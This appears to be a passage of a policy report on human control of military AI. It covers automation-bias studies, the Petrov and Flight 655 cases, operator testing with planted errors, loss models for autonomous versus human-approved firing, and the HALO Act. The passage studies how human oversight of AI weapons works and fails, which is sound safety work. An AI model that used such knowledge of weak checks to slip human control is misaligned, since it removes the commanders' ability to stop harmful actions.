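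The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to how much control a person has. An officer who has two seconds to approve each of the coastal battery's shots is in the loop, but has much less control than an officer on the loop who has ten minutes' warning and live video from a patrolling fighter while supervising an automatic battery.

*Principles into Practice* calls the terms "deeply ambiguous" because it is often unclear which loop people mean. A commander who approves a list of 300 targets on Monday is in the loop for choosing targets, but may be out of the loop when the drones attack on Tuesday. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) argues that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to distance people further from the systems they are supposed to oversee.

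American policy rarely uses this vocabulary. *Principles into Practice* found only one commitment to a human in the loop in the Pentagon's strategy and policy, the promise about nuclear weapons in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues instead for "meaningful human control" of the Pentagon's AI. That phrase at least describes the right goal, but testers still need a way to tell whether control is meaningful.

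### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a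 supposed AI or human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and could change their answer. A random draw determined whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds.

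These figures measure how often people changed their minds, but not how often they were wrong to. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a supposedly well-tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence that background affects how much people rely on AI than that people rely on it too much.

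*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment, run in May 2025, that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

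The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. An army would want its officers to make this distinction, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in no physical danger.

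Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate distrust of AI, because Kahn and colleagues count any unchanged answer as a rejection. They describe the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it includes 516 cadet trials, almost as many as the 524 easier rounds in which cadets would be expected to receive any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch.

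Long experience with a good system may also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a targeting program is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all recommendations are uncaught errors. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1%, but the operators become less careful and catch only 10% of the errors, so 0.9% of recommendations are uncaught errors. The new version is still safer, but the human check adds very little. A ministry that assumed operators still caught 80% of errors would expect a rate of only 0.2%.

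### The 1983 false alarm and Flight 655

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He dismissed the alarm as false. He had reason to doubt it because the reported missiles were few, the warning system was new, and ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

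The Carnegie Council describes Petrov as a "human in the loop", but another officer in the same position might have passed the warning on. Petrov's judgement was useful because he understood the system's weaknesses and had another source of information. He was less protected from the consequences, since his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported it as an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

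The crew seems to have misread the system's correct output rather than distrusted it. The displays showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. Kahn and colleagues treat the crew's rejection of the output as algorithm aversion, which is a little too simple.

Petrov helped to prevent a disaster in 1983 by doubting a machine that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew caused one in 1988 by acting against correct data. Neither always trusting the machine nor always trusting the person would have worked in both cases. Two cases cannot show which kind of mistake is more common, but they suggest that good judgement depends on the conditions in which people work. Petrov was not under fire and could compare two sources, while the crew expected an attack and had the crucial fact in a form that was easy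 to misread.

### Decision support and the new targeting doctrine

A decision-support system leaves a person formally in charge, so its safety depends heavily on how well that person reviews its advice. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says such software can find targets, match weapons to them, propose plans and estimate harm to civilians. An officer who approves a strike may therefore be choosing among options that software has already selected and described. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that asking a person to approve a specific strike comes far too late in the process.

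The Minab school strike supports their point. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in the Iran campaign and attributes the strike to flawed intelligence. Even if that is right, a reviewer who saw only the flawed intelligence could not have caught the mistake.

Directive 3000.09 does not fill this gap because it governs weapons, and a program that recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon under its definitions. Maven therefore does not have to pass the senior review required for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's testing manual does cover AI-enabled decision support, and commanders remain bound by the law of armed conflict. But that law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI, according to a report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The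 report quotes Hegseth telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That may well be true, but it leaves out how long those people had and what they could check.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement but also, as Liang notes, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would write the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal. This would make the directive harder to weaken but would not by itself extend it to decision support.

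American doctrine may meanwhile be giving people a more passive role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the armed services choose and attack targets. The Pentagon has not released the text, but Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported on the change in June. According to a summary of that report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures, whereas the revision would let AI start some steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the revision's description of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and its warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

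The quoted passages don't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that the revision ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. A step that AI starts could be an attack, but could also be a request for new satellite images or a search for aircraft within range. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

The revision could still change what happens when an officer is too overloaded to act. The process stalls if a person must start every step, but it continues if AI starts the steps and the officer only monitors them. Automation bias is more dangerous when the officer only monitors, because an officer who fails to notice a problem has in effect approved the action.

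### Planting errors among the recommendations

Airports test their security staff with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. Military testers could similarly plant errors in targeting recommendations and record how many errors operators caught, how many sound recommendations they refused and how long they took to decide.

Suppose testers give each of four teams 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which contain planted errors. The invented results show why all three measurements matter.

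| Team's approach | Errors caught, out of 50 | Sound recommendations refused, out of 950 | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 5 seconds |
| Refuses half at random | 25 | 475 | 50.0% | 5 seconds |
| Checks quickly | 15 | 57 | 90.8% | 20 seconds |
| Checks carefully | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 90 seconds |

The team that approves everything makes the largest share of correct decisions but provides no oversight. The number of errors caught can also be misleading, because the team that refuses at random catches more than the team that checks quickly. Careful checking prevents 40 bad strikes but blocks 95 good ones. It is worthwhile if a bad strike does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as refusing a good one. The real threshold may be lower, because an officer can often approve a refused target after a second look.

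The number of reviewers a force needs depends on how long each check takes. At 90 seconds each, 1,000 checks take 25 hours, so four people on eight-hour shifts could keep up with the Iran campaign's opening pace of a thousand targets a day. If each check took half an hour, perhaps because the reviewer had to obtain a fresh image, the force would need 63 people. That is about three times as many as the 20 in the Army's Maven exercise team, but far fewer than the 2,000 whose performance that team matched. An armed force can therefore carry out real review of planned strikes if it uses some of the labour it has saved. Extra staff would be less useful to an air-defence crew, which may have only seconds to decide about each aircraft.

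The planted errors should resemble errors that occur in war. Some should be in the underlying data, such as an old map that marks a school as a barracks. Testers should also include cases like Flight 655, in which the system correctly shows a harmless aircraft but the crew expects an attack. A test with only strike recommendations would not show whether operators fire when the data indicate no threat.

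Operators will be unusually alert if they know they are being tested, or if one recommendation in 20 is wrong instead of the usual one in 1,000. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of the objects they are looking for when those objects are rare. The best remedy is to plant errors occasionally during long exercises, with tired crews and a commander pressing for results. Planting errors in live operations would be more realistic, but an error the operator missed could lead to a real strike unless the software reliably withdrew it first.

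Even a large test measures a team's catch rate imprecisely. A team that catches 40 of 50 errors could plausibly have a true rate from about 67% to 89%, so small differences between teams may be due to chance. Testers should pool results from many sessions before comparing teams or procedures.

The same test could show which safeguards work if half of the teams used a safeguard and half did not. Wondrasek describes several that Eli Talbert has proposed, including hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Another requires that the analyst who finds a target not be the commander who authorises the attack. Recording a first judgement would also avoid the counting problem in the West Point study, because testers could tell a refusal from an answer that was already right.

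### When the person makes things worse

Some intervention causes errors. The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 happened after an operator switched a battery to "ready", and the Vincennes crew perceived a threat that their own system did not show. People can also escalate out of anger, fear or a wish to look firm when a machine would not. A government may want to remove people from a launch decision to make its threats more credible.

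The criterion should therefore reward intervening correctly rather than often, so the test counts sound recommendations refused as well as errors caught. In the example, 5% of recommendations were wrong. If only one of every 1,000 were wrong, and the careful team caught errors and refused sound recommendations at the same rates as before, it would catch 0.8 errors on average and refuse about 100 sound recommendations per 1,000. Its checks would then be worthwhile only if a mistaken strike did at least about 125 times as much harm as refusing a sound recommendation.

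Human approval of each shot might do more harm than good on a ship under missile attack, because the ship could be lost if the person refuses to fire at a real missile. Approval might be justified even at a ratio of 125 for the coastal battery on a tense but peaceful boundary, where letting a reconnaissance aircraft pass would do very little harm and shooting it down could start a war.

A force can also make it easier to stop an attack than to start one. It could let any member of the crew halt an engagement, but require a second person to read the data independently before the crew fires on an aircraft that the system shows as civilian. On the Vincennes, a second reading of the altitude might have saved the airliner. The delay would be dangerous if an enemy sent a bomber with a civilian transponder code, so the crew should practise the second reading until it takes only a few seconds.

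## What the criteria cost, and how to weigh them

Some stability criteria make a weapon less effective. For example, checking an aircraft's altitude a second time takes a few seconds, during which a real missile would fly several kilometres closer. Other criteria make a weapon more useful, and a few conflict with each other.

### Where the criteria help, cost and conflict

Commanders can make fuller use of a weapon that keeps to its orders. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, American commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Army had paid for a very fast system but could not use its full speed. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), by the engineers responsible for much of the American arsenal's safety, argues that although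 it is easy to make a bomb safer by giving up readiness, a safer bomb may also make a higher state of readiness tolerable. Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that commanders also need logs of what the software recommended, and on what evidence, to diagnose mistakes and improve tactics as well as to hold people accountable.

Waiting for approval can make a force less effective. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires on the software's recommendation, and the other waits for a person to review it. The strike comes late, and the allies waste surveillance flights and fuel. Halting whenever the radio link fails can be worse, because an enemy with a jammer can then choose when the weapon halts.

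The criteria can also conflict, because an enemy can attack the link that lets people stop a weapon. Sandia Corporation favoured coded switches that headquarters could operate remotely, but warned that they might let an enemy disable a significant part of the arsenal. It also noted that every circuit that monitors a bomb's condition could carry stray current, and concluded that in some cases it was best not to monitor.

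Tight limits can conflict with human intervention. Suppose the coastal state orders its crew to fire on every military aircraft that crosses the boundary and ignores two warnings. Testers can easily check whether the battery complies. But an officer who recognises a lost training flight and holds fire has disobeyed the order. The state can avoid this by writing limits that permit firing but never require it.

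### The always/never problem

Armed forces have faced these tradeoffs longest with nuclear weapons. A government wants these weapons to always work when its leaders order an attack and never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two demands conflict because nearly any lock that prevents an unauthorised launch might also prevent an authorised one.

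The best-known lock is the permissive action link, which keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. *Always/Never*, a Sandia National Laboratories documentary about the history of weapon safety, traces it to the Kennedy administration, which wanted greater assurance that nobody could use the weapons it shared with NATO allies without the president's consent. But if an attack cuts communications before the code arrives, the crew may be unable to use the weapon in time.

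Governments can design a nuclear force to "fail safe", so that crews cannot fire without central approval, or to "fail deadly", so that they can still fire if their leaders are dead or out of contact. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) argues that the important choice is when to move from the first to the second. Every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the physical ability to fire, but some do so in peacetime and others only well into a war. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would probably loosen it early in a war with India, for fear that its communications would not survive.

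Loosening control of nuclear weapons early in a crisis is dangerous because nuclear war may still be preventable. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use the weapons at that stage makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a recognised red line. Automation can also loosen control. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that a country afraid of losing its command network may automate early warning or parts of its launch procedure.

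The Department of Defense's stated aim for nuclear weapons is "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". This limits safety to what operational requirements allow, but doesn't specify who decides which requirements justify risking an accident. Conventional weapons raise the same question, and the tradeoff is easier to quantify for them.

### Twenty missiles and 2,000 harmless contacts

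Suppose 20 missiles are flying towards the coastal state's capital while 2,000 harmless contacts, mostly aircraft, appear on the battery's radar. The battery can run in three modes. In fully autonomous mode, the crew is out of the loop. In supervised mode, the crew is on the loop and can cancel a shot. In approval mode, the crew is in the loop, and an officer must approve each shot.

Suppose one wrongful shot, which downs a harmless aircraft, does as much harm as *W* missiles getting through. The total loss is then the number of missiles that get through plus *W* times the expected number of wrongful shots. The results in the table are invented.

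| Mode | Missiles that get through | Expected wrongful shots | Loss if *W* = 0.1 | Loss if *W* = 5 | Loss if *W* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 | 101 |
| Supervised | 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4 | 22 |
| Approval for each shot | 6 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 11 |

Supervision lets through one more missile than full autonomy and prevents 1.6 wrongful shots, so it is worthwhile if *W* is above 1/1.6, or about 0.6. Approval lets through four more missiles than supervision and prevents another 0.3 wrongful shots, so it is worthwhile only if *W* is above 4/0.3, or about 13.

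In open war, *W* can be very low. If each missile that gets through kills 20 people and the harmless contacts are friendly fighters with crews of two, *W* is 0.1 and full autonomy is best. Course slides on the Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) imply a *W* of less than 0.01. They put the possible toll of a missed missile in the thousands, at a time when crews feared nuclear, biological or chemical warheads, and the toll of a wrongly downed aircraft at under ten. These figures count only deaths, not the lost aircraft or the damage to trust among allies. If the contacts include airliners with 100 people on board, *W* is at least 5 and supervision is best.

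In a tense peace, most of the harm from a wrongful shot may come from what happens afterward. Suppose such a shot has a 1 in 40 chance of starting a war as bad as 2,000 missile hits. *W* is then 50, and approval is best even though six of the 20 missiles get through.

The table also assumes that an attack is certain, but in peacetime one is unlikely. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100, the expected number of missiles that get through falls to a hundredth of its value in the table, while the harmless aircraft still fly past every night. The points at which the best mode changes also fall to a hundredth of their values, to about 0.006 and 0.13. Approval would then be best even if a wrongful shot did no more harm than killing a crew of three.

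Once missiles are landing, a wrongful shot can no longer start the war, so *W* falls sharply. This suggests that the crew should use approval mode until it has confirmed an attack before switching to a faster one, much as Narang's nuclear states loosen control when war comes. But a false alarm could trigger the switch, as in the second Patriot shootdown, or a rival could trigger it deliberately by firing one cheap rocket while airliners were still in the air. The crew should therefore have to confirm the attack with a second sensor before switching, and the battery should return to approval mode after a set time.

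### How much performance approval really costs

Large, sudden attacks provide the strongest argument that the criteria would make military AI less effective. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) argues that the speed AI offers in war comes largely from letting machines choose targets and fire by themselves. Kuntz imagines an army advancing on an undefended border about 100 miles away. To stop it, the defender would have to find every tank, assign a missile to each and launch them all quickly, which might be possible only if the network fired autonomously. Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptors autonomously, reportedly stops 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers and takes about 15 seconds from launch to impact.

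MIT OpenCourseWare gives the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, as three to four minutes. An officer who needed 15 seconds to approve each shot could approve 14 in three and a half minutes, so the last six of 20 simultaneous missiles would land while the shots against them were still waiting for approval. Two officers could approve all 20 shots in two and a half minutes, and another officer costs much less than another battery. If a second officer cut the number of missiles that get through from six to three, approval would be better than supervision once *W* exceeded about 3, instead of 13.

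The Defense Science Board (2005) provides some evidence that more human control is practical. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriots ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design was needed for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended more operator control, even though it expected later conflicts to be more demanding. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, an Army research team had also called for effective operator control and a fresh look at how much expertise crews need.

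The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles, which is about twice as many friendly aircraft per missile as the autonomous battery in the example. Nobody can tell from that record how many missiles would have got through if an officer had approved each shot, because there is no record of the same war fought under that rule.

No published trial appears to test the same battery against the same attack with and without human approval. Kuntz finds no sign that the Pentagon has department-wide measures for predicting how accurate its algorithms will be in combat. Panter complains in *DoD's AI Balancing Act* that supporters and opponents of military AI both make claims that need more evidence, and that is true here. A ministry could gather much of the missing evidence fairly cheaply by running the same simulated attacks in all three modes with ordinary crews.

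The clearest documented case of a safety feature reducing performance is the W47, the nuclear warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. In the late 1950s, designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory could not make the warhead inherently safe against an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive. A pause in nuclear testing prevented further trials, so they added a mechanical safety device. *Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) reports that the device corroded and failed to finish arming in many of the warheads sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged.

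For a time, meeting the "never" requirement had seriously compromised the "always" requirement. Livermore solved the problem by replacing the warhead's primary, its first stage, with one that was safe without the device. The problem had come from adding safety to a design that lacked it. Miller and colleagues told the story to argue for continued nuclear testing, and the fix did need a test, but the case also shows that a tradeoff in one design may disappear in the next. If an AI weapon performs badly because a stop mechanism was added late in its development, that is weak evidence that all stop mechanisms reduce performance.

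Kreps also suggests saving people's time for doubtful cases. The force would act immediately on the software's high-confidence identifications, have a person review the medium-confidence ones and gather more information on the rest. An officer facing 20 missiles might then need to examine only three or four of them.

Kreps wants every service and ally to use the same confidence thresholds, but the right threshold depends on *W*, the loss from a mistaken shot relative to the loss from a missile getting through. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that a contact is a missile, and an interceptor always hits. Holding fire has an expected loss of *p*, and firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*. Firing is better when *p* is above *W*/(1 + *W*), which is 9% when *W* is 0.1, 83% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 50. A threshold that suits a city under bombardment would be reckless on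 a peaceful border. Allies could agree on the formula and on who sets *W*, but they should not fix one percentage for every situation. The method also fails if the software's probabilities are wrong, as they might have been for the British Tornado.

### Weighted sums

Officials choosing between systems often want to combine all the criteria in one score. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which they mark each system on every criterion, multiply each mark by that criterion's weight and add the results. This is easy to explain, but the outcome can depend on how they scale the marks.

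Suppose an office gives the best of the three battery modes 100 marks on each criterion, the worst 0, and the other a mark in proportion. It weights stopping missiles at 40% and avoiding wrongful shots at 60%. Supervision scores 82.5, approval 60 and full autonomy 40. Then somebody adds a fourth option, leaving the battery switched off, which lets all 20 missiles through and never hits a harmless aircraft. This widens the range on both criteria, and approval now beats supervision by 86.5 to 85.9. An official who preferred approval could therefore make it win by adding an option that nobody would choose.

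A weighted sum can also give the highest score to a weapon with a dangerous weakness, such as taking ten minutes to stop, if it is accurate enough. The method works better when the weights are exchange rates between real harms. In the battery example, the loss for supervision is 2 + 0.4*W*, however many other options the office considers.

### Minimum thresholds

Minimum thresholds prevent a good score on one criterion from making up for a very bad one on another. The United States has used them for nuclear weapons since 1968, after bombers carrying such weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for the arsenal, set limits on the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives these limits as one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions,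 and one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or crash.

Wolfgang notes that directly verifying even the looser limit would take far more parts than factories would ever make for the weapons. Engineers instead combine two independent safety subsystems, following the same reasoning as a run-time check. The thresholds have still been useful because they forced designers to change how they built warheads.

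A threshold covers only the risks it specifies. Walske's numbers apply to faulty components and leave out deliberate misuse. Seven years earlier, Sandia Corporation had judged the risk of parts failing spontaneously to be extremely low compared with other hazards, and had called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. The strictest number therefore applied to one of the risks that engineers understood best. Procedures such as the two-person rule dealt with human behaviour, but had no comparable numerical threshold. Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* that assessments of nuclear risk may still not adequately consider human error and judgement.

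Developers can also exploit thresholds. If a weapon must stop within 30 seconds, its maker has no reason to cut the time to five, and has good reason to argue for easy test conditions. A ministry can exploit them too, by setting each threshold just below the score of the system it already wants.

Strict thresholds may also rule out every option. If the coastal state allows at most four missiles to get through and at most 0.3 wrongful shots, none of its three modes qualifies. The Pentagon anticipated this problem for warheads and ranked their requirements. According to Miller and colleagues, nuclear safety came first, followed by size and weight, then protection against scattering plutonium, then reliability. When requirements conflicted, designers were to meet the higher one while giving up as little as possible of the lower. A ranking makes it possible to resolve conflicts quickly, but following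 it can mean giving up a lot of reliability for a tiny gain in safety.

### Expected loss

The third method multiplies the harm of each possible outcome, including rare disasters such as an unwanted war, by its probability and adds the results. Of the three, only this method lets a ministry calculate how much performance a given gain in stability is worth. The calculation with *W* is an example.

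Its weakness is that the answer can depend on a number nobody knows. In the tense peace, *W* was 50 because a wrongful shot had a 1 in 40 chance of starting a war. If the chance were 1 in 400, *W* would be 5 and supervision would be best. Testing the battery could not show which chance is right, so an official who wants a faster battery can choose the lower one. Rowan points out that estimates for an event that has never happened rest on little data and subjective judgement, and may miss ways it could happen.

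Safeguards can look wasteful when they are judged only by past losses. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* claims that safety upgrades to nuclear weapons provide several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal spending on safety. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so an estimate based only on past explosions would put the benefit of preventing one at zero. It would ignore very close calls, such as the one in 1961 when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. The accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them.

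Expected loss also depends on which harms the analyst counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* describes a 1957 study in which Sandia tried to work out an acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia recognised that comparing such an explosion with ordinary peacetime disasters neglects how the public would react. After a wrongful shot in a crisis, the other government's reaction may account for most of the harm.

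The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that average performance is not enough in nuclear command and control, where leaders need assurance about the worst case. This is a good reason to put thresholds ahead of expected loss for a nuclear launch system. It is less convincing for air defence, where holding fire may also, at worst, let a city be destroyed.

A ministry can combine the last two methods. It could set thresholds for measurable faults that are harmful in almost any scenario, such as straying outside the permitted area or taking too long to stop. It could then compare the expected losses of the systems and modes that pass, using a published range for *W* instead of a single figure. The coastal state only needs to know whether *W* is above or below 13. If its experts' estimates run from 20 to 500, approval is best across the whole range. If they run from 5 to 50, the best choice depends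 on which estimate is right, but adding a second officer might lower the switching point to about 3, which is below all of the estimates.

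## Who could apply the criteria, and whether rivals would accept them

A threshold affects what an army buys only if some office can refuse a system that fails it. That office needs enough staff, access to the software and independence from the people who want to field the system. Rival countries would also need a way to check each other's compliance, which is much harder.

### Testing bodies in the United States

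The armed services, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Test Resource Management Center share the work of testing military AI. The center looks after test ranges and other facilities. The House Armed Services Committee wants it to keep a register of sites across the country that the services could use, including university and company sites.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The stability criteria would add to its work, because testing with planted errors and surprise faults requires exercises that a hit-rate test does not.

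The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has the expertise to do some of this work, but it also supplies AI to the forces. Stanley, who leads the office, told Congress that it aimed to equip the most demanding military organisations with AI, and named Maven's team as one of its flagships. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill could create a similar conflict of interest. It would set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose commander, according to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, would be the main operational test authority for them. The command would have the crews and drones to run good tests, but it would also be judging equipment it wanted to use. Congress created the operational testing office in 1983 largely to avoid that arrangement.

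### The March 2026 request for an evaluation system

On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to evaluate AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT. It would include benchmarks for government tasks and a "harness", software that connects to any supplier's model, gives it those tasks and scores the results. The harness would also attack models with hostile prompts and simulate failing networks.

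The agencies want to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together, to see whether the team achieves better mission outcomes than either could separately (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). That comparison would be a good place to plant errors, but the request mentions workload, usability and mission performance, not how many errors operators catch, so a team that approves everything might still score well.

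The simulated network failures could help testers measure how long a halt takes when messages arrive late. The published descriptions don't mention running two opposing systems against each other, but a harness that accepts any model could probably do this with little extra work, which would make it useful for studying cascades.

### What the HALO Act would require

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would put many of these ideas into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, and it addresses each of the four criteria to some degree.

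| Criterion | Requirement in the HALO Act | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorised limits | The weapon may not widen its permitted actions, targets, area, time or context without explicit human authorisation | The highest acceptable rate of breaches |
| Time to stop | Trained operators must have clear procedures for terminating and disabling every function | How many seconds this may take |
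| Resistance to cascading interactions | Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and use adaptive adversaries | Whether to test opposing automated systems against each other |
| Preserved human intervention | A designated commander must have ultimate control over the use of force | Whether to test that operators have time to judge and refuse, which is optional |

The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could apply to a general responsible for thousands of weapons, who could answer for each engagement but not examine it in advance.

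The rule on lost communications is stricter. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The Pentagon's directive applies a similar rule only to semi-autonomous weapons, so the bill would extend it to the weapons that armies most want for jammed battlefields. But the wording seems to let an operator select "general classes" of targets in advance. An officer who chose "air-defence radars" before launch might satisfy the rule, and the weapon could keep searching for radars to attack by itself.

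The bill would require a new senior review of a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures changed materially. This addresses the problem of clean test records that no longer apply, but the bill doesn't define a material change. If a supplier updated its model every month, senior officials would have to review each weapon at least a dozen times a year or decide that most updates were not material.

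The coastal battery would probably pass a review under the HALO Act. The Act keeps the directive's exemption for supervised defences of bases and ships, but not if they cover densely populated areas, so a battery protecting the capital would need a review. Reviewers would have to certify that it could distinguish military targets from civilian ones, which it did 99% of the time in trials. The crew had also authorised it to fire on military aircraft that ignored a warning. The bill's main requirements do not apply to unarmed platforms, so they would not cover a drone that only searched for a rival's missile submarines.

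The enforcement provisions are severe but inconsistent. The Secretary of Defense would have to review every covered weapon in service and immediately stop using any whose compliance he could not attest to. But under another section, he would have to report twice a year on non-compliant weapons and justify their "continued fielding". Congress would have to settle which rule applied during a war.

Schiff's bill went to the Armed Services Committee. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) presented it as a contribution to the annual defence bill, but Liang reports that the committee's June draft mostly followed a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons instead. That draft also requires supervision, a means of termination and manual fail-safes, and would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator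 Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses. The record under the HALO Act would cover incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, but the Act doesn't mention near misses. These are especially useful for judging stability because they are more common than disasters and provide evidence sooner. The false report about the Chinese ship would be an obvious entry in the draft's record.

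Other proposals overlap with these. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill of 17 July that would require a person to make the final decision on lethal force. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the previous year's defence act already contains a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, still see important gaps in civilian protection. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill negotiated with the House. That text may differ from the June draft on any of these points.

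### Britain's reliance on allies

Britain would have to apply the criteria to technology that comes partly from other countries. On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed on 22 September. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

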